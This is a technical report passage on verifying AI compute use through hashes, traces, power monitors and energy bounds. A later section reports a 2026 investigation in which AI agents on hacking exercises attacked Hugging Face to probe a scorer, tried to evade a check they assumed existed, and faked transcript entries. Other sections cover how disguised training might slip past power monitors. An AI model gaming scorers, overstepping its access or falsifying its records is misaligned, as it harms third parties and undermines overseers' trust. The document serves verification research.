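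The values being multiplied do affect how much energy the hardware uses. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same multiplications on an A100 with values chosen to use a lot of energy and with values chosen to use little, and measured 1.84 and 0.82 picojoules per operation, respectively. A base model and its fine-tuned version would differ much less than that, since both contain ordinary trained weights. The energy measurements in that study also varied by 2 to 3% between A100s of the same type, and the content of the prompts would add further variation. Any difference due to fine-tuning might well be smaller than these variations.

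*TranScope* (2026) looks for traces of a model's training data in a processor's performance counters. It compares the readings for inputs similar to the training data with those for unfamiliar inputs of the same length. Because the amount of work is the same, the researchers attribute any difference to how the model responds. With a small language model on an Intel processor, they found differences in several counters, including clock cycles.

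A verifier might adapt this into a test of whether a model has seen certain data, but it would have to choose the inputs and run many of them because the effects are statistical. With that much access, it could compare the model's answers directly, which is likely to be more informative.

### Hashes of the weights

The simplest way to check for identical weights is to compare hashes. The operator registers a hash of the weights when it has the model tested, and trusted hardware later computes a hash of the weights on the chips that serve customers. If the hashes match, the weights are the same for all practical purposes. For a model spread over many chips, each chip can hash its own part, and a final hash of these hashes represents the whole model.

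A model's hash changes completely if a single parameter changes in the last decimal place, or if the same model is saved in another number format. An operator can also change every hash of a feed-forward part without affecting what it computes. In the standard design, this part calculates f(XA)B, where X is the input, A and B are the parameter matrices, and f acts on each number separately. If the operator reorders the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way, the result stays the same apart from rounding. A mismatch therefore shows that the stored numbers differ, but not whether the model behaves differently.

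The operator has to show that the hash comes from the model the chips are running, since a hash of a file on a disk doesn't rule out that they are running something else. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the hardware that can report which code and weights it holds. They expected minimal versions soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sees TEEs as a possible substitute for human trust, but finds it unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable.

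The report must also be fresh, or the operator could send yesterday's hash while running a different model today. The verifier can prevent this by sending a new random number each time, which the hardware includes in a signed reply, as Rahman and Tajdari propose for telemetry.

A hash of a model's weights exposes very little. The verifier cannot recover the weights from it, but can tell when the operator changes models and whether two sites run the same one. Anyone can compute the hash of public weights, so the verifier would also be able to tell if a company was using somebody else's open model unchanged.

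### Comparing memory with a declared model

A device that can read two models' weights can measure how much they differ. This helps trace lineage, since a model derived from another isn't expected to match it exactly. Scher and Thiergart's secure processor could make this comparison and report only the result.

The earlier example of low-rank adaptation used a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and two thin matrices of rank 8. Subtracting the original matrix from the adapted one leaves the product of the two thin matrices. This difference fills the whole matrix, but apart from rounding, 65,536 numbers are enough to describe it. Two models that started from different random numbers would almost never differ so simply. Finding this pattern in matrix after matrix would be strong evidence that one model came from the other, or that both came from the same base.

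Full fine-tuning leaves no such pattern, but a short run usually leaves the weights close to the base model's. This evidence weakens as training continues. An operator who wants to conceal a model's origin can also shuffle the rows and columns of its weight matrices, so the device would have to undo any shuffling before comparing them. The device also needs the right base model for comparison, which it won't have if the operator started from an undeclared model.

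This method is the most intrusive for an operator. The device has to read the memory while the chip is working, and the operator has to supply the declared weights and explain which block of memory holds which matrix. Everything valuable about the model passes through the device, along with any customer data in the key-value cache. Scher and Thiergart describe one design that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

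### Matching outputs

A verifier can also check a model by its answers. It gives the same text to the deployed model and a copy of the declared model, then compares the next token each chooses. If a base model and its fine-tuned version agree on 98% of tokens, and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all 500 tokens of an answer is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000.

But the verifier can't insist on a perfect match. Two types of GPU may round numbers differently and occasionally produce different tokens even with identical weights. If this happens once in 1,000 tokens, an honest operator has a 39% chance of at least one mismatch in 500. A fair test would compare the number of mismatches with the expected averages of 0.5 for the declared model and 10 for the fine-tuned one. If the service samples tokens at random, as many chatbots do, the operator also has to record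 the random numbers.

Nobody needs to read the chips' memory for this test, but a copy of the declared model has to run somewhere that both sides trust. The operator can cheat if it recognises the verifier's prompts, by sending those to the declared model and everyone else's to a different one.

Checking a sample of real traffic would prevent this, if the operator can't rewrite the traffic afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes network taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps would record only hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and the operator would have to send it to a secure facility for checking. That data would include customers' prompts, so the scheme would expose information from people who have nothing to do with the agreement. It also needs a separate device to remove messages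 hidden in network headers and the timing of the traffic.

In principle, cryptography can remove the need for a trusted copy. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator shows that an answer came from the weights it committed to, without revealing them. The main obstacle is speed. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), such proofs are still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. If the process were 2,000 times slower, a 10-second answer would take more than five and a half hours.

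Such a proof would not show how much work the chips did either. Kimpson and colleagues note that a "hollow" model, whose weights make the computation trivial, can pass these proofs with little compute. The operator could then declare a large model, do very little of the arithmetic it appears to require, and have capacity to spare. Counters or power readings might reveal this, which is a reason to combine a check on the weights with an outside measurement.

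A developer can also mark a model in advance. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) embeds a watermark in the intermediate results of Llama, Qwen and Phi models, and protected hardware on the device checks for it. This is meant to let device makers ensure that only authorised models run on their products. A similar watermark could identify a model as one on an approved list, but it would not prove that all the model's weights were unchanged.

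### What a trace of the experts gives away

Some of the evidence for a model's identity also reveals what people use it for. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from these choices, including *Expert selections in MoE models reveal (almost) as much as text*. A launch trace that lists the work of each expert could therefore expose customers' conversations even though it contains no words.

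The operator could add up the experts' work before handing over the trace, and the verifier could still estimate the layer's size. A verifier who wants to confirm the exact weights gains nothing from the per-expert detail, because a hash confirms them better and reveals less.

Hashes would also distinguish the five runs of the learning-rate search, because each run ends with different weights and so a different hash. The verifier would know that the operator had made five models, though none of the hashes contains the learning rate.

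## Identifying the experiment and its purpose

A verifier can use hashes of the weights to count the models that the learning-rate search produced, but not to learn what the researchers varied or compared, let alone why. The chances of learning that depend mainly on whether a researcher's choice changes the amount and order of the chip's work, or only the numbers it works on.

### Shapes, timing and values

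A GPU multiplies two matrices of a given size in the same way whatever numbers they contain. Experimental choices that change the matrix sizes therefore appear in a complete launch trace, and often in timing and power measurements, but choices that change only the numbers usually don't appear in any of these.

| What the researchers vary | What changes on the chip | Visible in a launch trace? |
|---|---|---|
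| Width | Sizes of the parameter matrices | Yes |
| Depth | Number of times the layer's sequence repeats | Yes |
| Batch size | Rows of data in each step | Yes, apart from padding |
| Sequence length | Work done by attention | Yes |
| Number format | GPU kernels, speed and energy per operation | Yes |
| Parallelism | Each chip's share of the model; traffic between chips | Yes, with traces from all the chips |
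| Optimiser | Memory traffic in the optimiser step | Usually |
| Learning rate | One number in the update | Usually not |
| Random seed | Starting values and order of the examples | Only if the examples differ in length |
| Data mixture | Tokens in each batch | Only through lengths or the choice of experts |
| Labels | Answers the model learns to give | Only through lengths or the choice of experts |
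| Reward definition | Scores in reinforcement learning | Not at first |

The number format is easy to detect. NVIDIA's published peak speed for the A100 is 19.5 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in 16-bit formats. Kimpson and colleagues measured a 13.5-fold range in energy per operation across five formats. A change of optimiser is harder to detect but still visible. With 32-bit numbers, plain gradient descent reads each parameter and its gradient and writes the parameter back, which moves 12 bytes per parameter, compared with 28 for Adam.

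The GPU kernel launches are normally the same at any learning rate, even at zero, where the model never changes. However, some compilers write the learning rate into the kernel as a constant, so anyone who can read the compiled code can find it. A rate that is far too high may make the loss shoot up, and the researcher may then stop the run early, though runs stop early for many reasons.

Whether the data show up in the trace depends on how the software prepares them. Training software often packs examples by joining them end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. Every batch then has the same shape, whatever text it contains. Without packing or padding, the length of each example appears in the trace. A new data mixture may then be visible, and so may a new random seed, because it changes the order of the examples.

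A change in values can also affect timing later. Suppose researchers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to maths problems, and change the scoring program so that long answers lose points. The scoring runs on the host, so the GPU's work is the same at first. Over the next few hundred steps, the model learns to write shorter answers, so decode takes fewer passes. A verifier could measure the change in length but could not tell whether the researchers had penalised length or the model had found quicker ways to reach the answer.

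### Guessing the design from a set of runs

Several runs together can suggest a design even when each one alone looks ordinary. Suppose a cluster trains four models in two weeks, with 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, each on 20 tokens of text per parameter. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. The four runs take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, 4.8 × 10¹⁸, 1.9 × 10¹⁹ and 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the computation quadruples with each doubling in model size.

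This looks like a scaling study, in which researchers train a series of small models, plot the final loss against the computation, and extend the curve to predict how well a much larger model would do. Such a study can guide the design of a very large model while using very little computing power itself. The four runs together take about 1% of the 10²² operations at which the draft treaty's approval requirement begins. But other explanations fit the same trace:

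- The company is making one product in four sizes, for devices with different amounts of memory.
- An engineer is working up to a large run and fixing bugs at each size.
- Somebody is testing how well the cluster copes as models grow.
- Researchers want to know whether larger models are easier to talk out of their safety training.
- Different teams share the cluster, and the neat progression is a coincidence.
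- The operator wants the verifier to think it is a scaling study.

The rest of the record can make some of these explanations less likely. A test of the cluster would probably stop after a few hundred steps, well short of the 16 billion tokens that the largest model received. Products usually get much more training than this and later run on chips that serve customers. A safety study is harder to distinguish from the scaling study because it needs the same four models, so the training traces would be identical. The researchers might well use one set of models for both. The comparison that turns four runs into a scaling study needs only four pairs of numbers, and somebody may do it on a laptop.

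When all the runs have the same shape, their end times can help identify the experiment's purpose. Suppose 16 runs start together, eight stop after 1,000 steps, four more after 2,000 and two more after 4,000. Somebody is probably searching for good settings and dropping the worst runs at each stage. Researchers who repeat one setting with different random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance, would normally let every run finish. The verifier could conclude that this was a search and identify the winning run without knowing its settings.

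### Three fine-tuning runs

A harder case is a set of three runs that differ only in their data. Suppose researchers fine-tune three copies of an 8-billion-parameter dense language model (one without separate experts). All three runs use the same code and settings and take 1,000 steps. Each step processes 64 packed sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 131,072 tokens.

The safety run uses dangerous requests paired with refusals, and the coding run uses programming problems paired with worked solutions. The shuffled run is a control that uses the same problems and solutions as the coding run but pairs them at random, so nearly every solution is for the wrong problem. If the shuffled model improves on a coding test as much as the coding model does, the improvement came from learning the format rather than learning to solve problems.

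A rule that restricts capability research but encourages safety research would treat the safety run and the coding run differently. The shuffled run belongs with the coding run only because the two are compared. A similar control could equally be part of a safety experiment.

The launch traces of the three runs would contain the same GPU kernels, with the same input sizes, in the same order. If the software didn't pack the examples, the verifier would have more evidence. Refusals tend to be shorter than programs, so the safety run would probably be distinguishable. Even the shuffled run would differ from the coding run. Suppose one problem has 100 tokens and a 900-token solution, and another has 500 tokens and a 100-token solution. In the coding run, the two examples have 1,000 and 600 tokens. If the shuffled run swaps the solutions, they have 200 and 1,400. The total number of tokens is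 the same, but attention compares the tokens within each example pair by pair, which makes 1.36 million pairs in the coding run and 2 million in the shuffled run.

Performance counters would add little, since every run executes the same instructions on the same amount of data. The counters for the chip's cache might differ slightly, but only because each run looks up the rows for its own tokens in the vocabulary table. This difference would mostly disappear between the coding and shuffled runs, which use the same tokens overall.

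The traffic between chips would not distinguish the three runs either, because each step involves 16 gigabytes of two-byte gradients in all of them. The once-a-second NVML readings would also show the same load and memory use.

It is less certain whether a probe on the supply current could detect a change of data. Gargiulo and Kulp varied the training method but not the data, recording full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients over several small batches before each update). A verifier could use their repeated recordings to measure how much the signal varies when the work is the same, then check whether changing the data makes a larger difference. Their classifier might miss a difference only in the absolute size of the current.

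A device that could read the chip's memory would make the experiment quick to identify. The memory holds the training text as token numbers, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into words. A few hundred tokens would be enough to tell refusals from programs. Somebody would have to notice that the solutions don't fit the problems to recognise the shuffled run. The operator would object to exposing its data, as it would with the weights.

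Questioning the finished models would be much more useful than comparing hashes of their weights, which would differ even if the researchers had changed only the random seed. The safety model should refuse more often and the coding model should write better programs, while the shuffled model should do neither.

The researchers would probably test the models themselves. If they ask each of the three models the same 500 questions in the same order, the same series of prompt lengths appears three times, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This may be the best evidence that the three runs belong together, although many teams use the same public tests. Answer lengths might also help. If the safety model answers most questions in 30 tokens and the coding model takes 600, the short answers may be refusals.

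Even someone who had read all three datasets might misjudge the experiment's purpose. Researchers could fine-tune a model on refusals to sell a safer product, or to find out how easily further training can remove the refusals.

### Reading text from the choice of experts

Low-level signals can contain information about the content of the work. For example, if the three runs used a mixture-of-experts model, the training data would affect how much work each expert did.

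An ordinary launch trace shows at most how many rows each expert processed in a step, but these totals can still depend on the subject of the text. Mixtral 8x7B routes each token to two of eight experts. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) compared its routing on general web text and maths problems, and found that it used certain pairs of experts more often than others, particularly on maths. The totals might therefore distinguish the safety run from the coding run. They would be less useful for distinguishing the coding run from the shuffled run, which uses the same tokens, although the router's choices also depend on the preceding text.

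However, a difference in totals does not necessarily reflect a difference in subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used a language model to describe what each expert responds to. One description failed because the expert responded to tokens that follow particular prefixes, such as "up", "off" and "we". A verifier who took that expert's workload as a sign of some topic would actually be measuring how often certain wording appears.

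The list of experts for each individual token contains far more information. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text from such lists alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks four of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits, and 24 layers up to 363 bits. Because the model uses some combinations much more than others, the entropies that Nuriyev and Kulp measured at each layer add up to 206 bits per token.

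Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits. Much of the 206 bits is repetition between layers or information about the surrounding text, but 206 bits is clearly enough to include the token's identity as well.

Nuriyev and Kulp ran a mixture-of-experts model over 100 million tokens of web text in chunks of 32 and recorded which experts it used for each token. They then trained other neural networks to predict the text from these records. A simple network that processed one token at a time got 63.1% of tokens right. A transformer that processed all 32 together got 91.2% right on text not used in its training, or about 29 tokens per chunk. The correct token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time.

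For these results, Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had the choices for every token at all 24 layers, knew how the model divides text into tokens, and could collect matching pairs of text and choices from a model of the same family. They did not measure the choices from outside the chip, but they cite earlier work by Ding and colleagues, who inferred the active experts from GPU performance counters, and consider power or electromagnetic readings a plausible source. When they replaced some of the choices with random ones to imitate measurement errors, accuracy fell, but the network still recovered part of the text.

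A verifier with this much access could read much of the data in all three fine-tuning runs, and might even notice that the shuffled solutions don't match their problems. But fine-tuning can change the router during a run, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a network trained on one model's choices works on another's. They also got their best results on 32-token chunks, which are shorter than most programming problems. If the verifier has only the number of rows per expert, the choices for 131,072 tokens are already mixed together.

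### Power and the values being multiplied

Even in a dense model, the data can affect power use, because a circuit uses energy mainly when it switches between 0 and 1. In A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, varying the values from all zeros to patterns chosen to maximize switching typically changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88 within one number format. The data's location in memory made a difference of only about 4%.

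The three fine-tuning runs would differ from each other much less than zeros differ from a worst-case pattern. Language models rescale their intermediate results at every layer, which keeps the numbers in a similar range whether the text is a refusal or a program. The shuffled run's loss would stay higher, so its gradients might well be larger. But doubling a floating-point number only changes its exponent, so larger gradients wouldn't necessarily cause much more switching.

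Each reading also adds up many operations. Even when a probe takes 10 million samples a second, an A100 at its peak 16-bit speed performs 31 million operations between samples. Countless sets of values would give the same total, so recovering the training text this way seems hopeless.

Telling two datasets apart is a more modest aim. The verifier would need only a small average difference that persisted for the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues used artificial values, so their measurements don't show whether real datasets differ enough. Switching one GPU back and forth between two datasets and comparing the recordings would be a fairly cheap test.

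### Research that looks like inference

Besides the runs in an experiment, research includes choosing the question, writing the code and interpreting the results. Most of this work leaves no trace on an accelerator when people do it, but all of it appears there as inference when an AI agent does it.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command, software runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses the output to write its next command. Suppose an agent manages the three fine-tuning runs. It reads 20,000 tokens of earlier results (prefill), then writes 3,000 tokens of planning and 800 tokens of code (decode). It starts the runs, waits, and reads their logs (prefill again). An agent that handles insurance claims could read and write the same amounts in the same order, so this pattern alone doesn't identify the work as AI research.

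An agent's loop may be recognisable, since the prompt grows with every turn and the model pauses while commands run. This would help distinguish agents from ordinary chat, but not agents doing research from agents doing other work, such as insurance. Fine-tuning runs started by an agent would appear as training, just as they would if a person had started them.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic, which published the figures that September, also analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If those agents made all of these decisions, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. The accelerators ran these decisions as prefill and decode.

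Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company based this figure on internal records of its work, including Slack messages. Nobody could have determined it by observing the accelerators, because Claude may run the same computation when it leads a task as when it follows detailed instructions.

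The same applies to Anthropic's estimate of the computing power it devotes to safety. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as safety work. Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, can involve training and inference. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often by running it forward and saving the intermediate results. Evaluation is mostly inference.

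To check the 6%, a verifier would have to know why each job was run, and people may disagree about that. A test of how well a model can break into computers is safety work if it informs a decision about release, but a team trying to improve the model's hacking might run the same test. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic itself calls computing power an imperfect measure of a lab's focus on safety, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

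Research can also speed up in ways that a count of chips and hours would not reveal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and that its researchers guessed that help from AI explained much of the change.

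METR relied on evidence from inside Anthropic. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish mentions benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of model progress and interviews with researchers. He also acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check. METR's team did not fully agree, and the acceleration may not extend to messier tasks that are hard to grade.

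### What a judgement of motive rested on

An investigation of a July 2026 attack illustrates how much evidence a claim about purpose can need. OpenAI agents working on a set of hacking exercises had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

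Whether the agent wanted answers to the exercises or clues about the scorer, the accelerators would have been running inference. The agent's actions might not have shown which motive it had either, since records of other attempts at the exercises could be useful for both purposes.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They matched messages to the agents that had written and read them. From this text they learned that many agents were already confident that their exercise was impossible, so a correct solution would have been of little interest. The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong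 way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but hundreds of agents were trying to get around it, which an investigator would have had no reason to suspect without the text.

METR is still careful about its conclusion. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the fakes found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

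There was also too much text for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. A chain of thought is also only what a model wrote down, and may leave out some of what influenced its behaviour.

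The case also suggests that a job can have more than one purpose. OpenAI ran the exercises to measure hacking ability, which many people would count as safety work, but the agents used the same computation to look for ways to cheat. A record that gave only OpenAI's purpose would have been accurate but would have left out the agents' attempts to cheat, which mattered most.

### Hard to decode or absent

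When a classifier can't tell the safety run from the coding run, there are two possible reasons. The signals may differ in a way that the classifier fails to pick up, or they may not differ at all. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, makes the distinction precise. For explanations A and B and a trace T,

odds after seeing T = odds before × P(T if A) ÷ P(T if B)

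Suppose the power readings from each training step are 1% more likely under A than under B. One step is very weak evidence, but 1,000 independent steps multiply the odds of A over B by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, which would convince most people. If the readings are equally likely under both explanations, even a million steps leave the verifier's odds unchanged, however good its classifier is.

A verifier can sometimes prove that a launch trace lacks certain information. If nothing in the program makes the launches depend on the learning rate, for example, the trace cannot contain it. A verifier cannot prove this for power measurements, because the values being computed always have some effect on the switching. It can only measure the effect and decide whether it is too small to use.

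Information that is absent from one signal may be present in another. The learning rate is missing from the launch trace but is stored in the host's memory. The launch trace of a dense model with packed data does not contain the fine-tuning text, but in a mixture-of-experts model much of the text can be recovered from the experts chosen for each token. Better sensors, more recordings or a better classifier may help when information is hard to decode, but the verifier needs a different source when the information is absent.

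Even a complete record of the hardware's activity may not reveal the research goal. Suppose two teams run the same safety experiment with the same code, data and random seed on identical chips. One team wants to make refusals more reliable, and the other wants to learn how to remove them. If the runs are bit-for-bit identical, complete copies of the chips' memory will be too. The researchers may have stated their goals only in conversation. If an AI agent started the run, its prompt may state the goal, but the verifier then has to trace the run back to that prompt.

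## Checking measurements against declared work

When a verifier can't tell from a trace what a chip was doing, it can still check whether the trace fits what the operator declared. This is easier because the verifier only has to know what the declared work looks like, whereas identifying unknown work requires knowing what every kind of work looks like, including disguised work.

Kimpson cites a lesson from research on network intrusions, that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. An agreement can limit what is permitted by requiring the operator to declare every workload, so that any other work breaks the rules. This also makes training harder to hide, because to avoid raising an alarm it would have to look like the particular work the operator declared, rather than merely unlike training.

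Scher and Thiergart proposed a check of this kind. An inspector with temporary access to the code watches the operator run its most common permitted workloads, such as inference with its popular models, and records power, network traffic and similar readings. The inspector later compares new readings with these recordings, and needs the code again only if the readings differ or the workloads change. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop this in under two years. They worried that the code shown to inspectors might not be the code that actually ran, and that inspectors might leak it, so they suggested inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home. Baker and colleagues proposed making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware, which requires the operator's chips to produce similar signals.

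### A monitor fitted only to declared work

Kimpson found no earlier test of such a check that used a sensor outside the chip. The experiment ran the 168-million-parameter model described earlier on one H200, with a current probe on the H200's auxiliary supply. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The prohibited work was ordinary training and training under five disguises, which included alternating training with inference and running the two side by side as separate processes. The 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings.

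The monitor cuts a recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. It then scores the windows with an isolation forest. Each of the forest's 500 trees splits the windows at random values of randomly chosen features until every window is separate. A window unlike the rest takes few splits to separate and gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to declared work alone, so a high score means only that the window is unlike that work.

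The verifier also needs a threshold. Kimpson fitted the forest to one set of reference recordings of declared work and chose the threshold from a separate set, at the score that 5% of that set's windows exceeded. For continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when the monitor flags three of five consecutive windows, and ends after five unflagged windows in a row.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows under every disguise, although the forest had never been given an example of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The recordings cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, about as short as the three-of-five rule allows. In 47 of the 188, an alarm was already on when the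 episode began, probably left over from the previous episode.

The monitor raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It served decode for only 28 minutes, and the test day had no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but so short a recording is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or 6,300 an hour across 1,000 chips.

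The margin between declared and undeclared work was also thin. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The overlap came only from the first window of each decode run. The threshold was 0.629, but it was based on two short recordings, and resampling them moved it as high as 0.641. The hidden run closest to declared work never scored below 0.658.

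None of the disguises was designed with knowledge of the monitor, and Kimpson did not test the one that had been hardest for the earlier classifiers. A classifier trained on labelled examples from the same GPU did nearly as well as the monitor, which needs no such examples but depends entirely on its reference.

### Loud and silent failures

Suppose an operator declares decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. The reference is then incomplete, even though nobody has cheated. When Kimpson built a monitor from such a reference, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the inspectors can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

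In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. One such failure came from a mistake that an honest inspector could make. The recordings used to fit the forest contained only decode, but those used to set the threshold also contained idling. Because the forest had not been fitted on idle windows, it gave them high scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also stopped flagging prefill, which hid a second mistake, the omission of prefill from both sets of recordings.

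A reference can also fail without anyone noticing if the operator contaminates it by training during the recording, so inspectors have to control what the chip runs during that time. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors measure one item as a template for the others and the hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

When a monitor raises no alarms, inspectors can't tell from that alone whether it works. The forest needs no examples of training, but inspectors need some to test it. These are positive controls, meaning work that they know to be training. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so useful controls have to resemble the disguised training that the inspectors are worried about.

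References also need recordings from several days. In an exploratory test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. On average, these flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, though the flagging rules differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Idling varied more between days than decode did. The full reference flagged 9% of the idle windows from one day and 0.1% of those from the day before, and Kimpson doesn't explain the difference.

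### What an alarm means

An alarm means that the chip ran something unlike its declared work, but not necessarily training. On the test day, the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of nearly an hour of non-AI work. The alarm was correct because nobody had declared that work, but a verifier who took every alarm as evidence of training would have made a false accusation. A verifier also can't use the size of the score to tell hidden training from non-AI work, because both score in the same range.

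The monitor also flagged every window of a run that performed the computations of training but discarded every update. An alarm therefore doesn't show that anyone has trained a model, even when the computation that triggered it has the form of training.

Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation rather than a finding of guilt. The operator may have made an error or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. Somebody then has to look at the code, the job records or the chip itself.

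The absence of an alarm is weak evidence in a similar way. If the operator declares that a chip is serving a certain model to customers, a normal trace supports only the claim that the chip is running decode much like the reference decode. A fine-tuned version of the model would probably pass, and so might an AI agent that uses the declared model to design experiments, because current measurements identify the class of workload but not the model or its purpose.

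### Why one power trace fits many workloads

A declaration may state the amount of work as well as the kind, and a compute threshold requires the amount. Checking the amount with a power meter is difficult because, although every operation uses energy, some use more than others.

The equation P = rF + P₀, used earlier for re-execution, follows from how a chip uses power. Suppose the chip's clock ticks f times a second, and in each tick the chip completes n operations and its circuits use energy e for switching. Switching then uses ef watts, and the chip performs F = nf operations a second. Since f = F/n, the switching power is (e/n)F, so the energy per operation is r = e/n. The overhead P₀ is the power the chip draws whether or not it computes, for example through leakage and cooling.

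The clock speed no longer appears in r. At a fixed voltage, running the same operations faster uses more power but no more energy per operation. But faster clocks usually require a higher voltage, and e grows with the square of the voltage, so the clock speed still matters indirectly.

A meter measures only total power, P. For any overhead power P₀ and energy per operation r that the hardware allows, an operation rate of F = (P − P₀) ÷ r gives the same reading. Suppose an A100 draws a steady 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 220 watts could power 1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 2.2 picojoules each, or 2 × 10¹⁴ at 1.1 picojoules. Both rates are within the chip's peak speed. Kimpson and colleagues measured almost exactly this range of energies for 16-bit multiplication on an A100, mostly by changing the numbers they multiplied.

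The same argument applies at every moment of a changing trace, so a more accurate meter wouldn't show which workload ran. Real chips can't change their clock or power arbitrarily fast, which rules out some possibilities. Kimpson and colleagues left this limit for later work and considered only the total energy over a period.

### A limit on hidden computation

The total still puts a limit on how much an operator can hide. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier trusts the meter, and that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. They then ask how much more work could have run without the energy looking too high. Their formula uses these quantities:

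- C is the number of operations the chip could perform in the period at its peak speed in the declared format.
- h is the share of C that the declared work takes up.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy that an operation of the declared work might use.
- r_hidden is the lowest energy that a hidden operation might use.
- ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy possible over the period.
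- γ is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared format.

The largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude, as a multiple of C, is

β = the smaller of [h(r_high − r_low) + ΔE₀ ÷ C] ÷ r_hidden and (1 − h)γ

The left expression is an energy limit. The verifier has to accept a total as large as an honest operator might reach by running the declared work at its highest energy with the highest overhead. A dishonest operator could run the same work at its lowest energy with the lowest overhead and use the difference for hidden operations. The right expression is a capacity limit. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so the hidden work has to fit into the remaining 1 − h.

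At its peak of 312 trillion operations a second, an A100 has a capacity C of 3.12 × 10¹⁵ operations over ten seconds. If declared 16-bit work uses half of that capacity, an uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation adds up to about 1,700 joules. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, which adds another 412 joules. Together, this energy would be enough for about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ hidden operations, or 1.33 times C, at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest figure for 8-bit operations.

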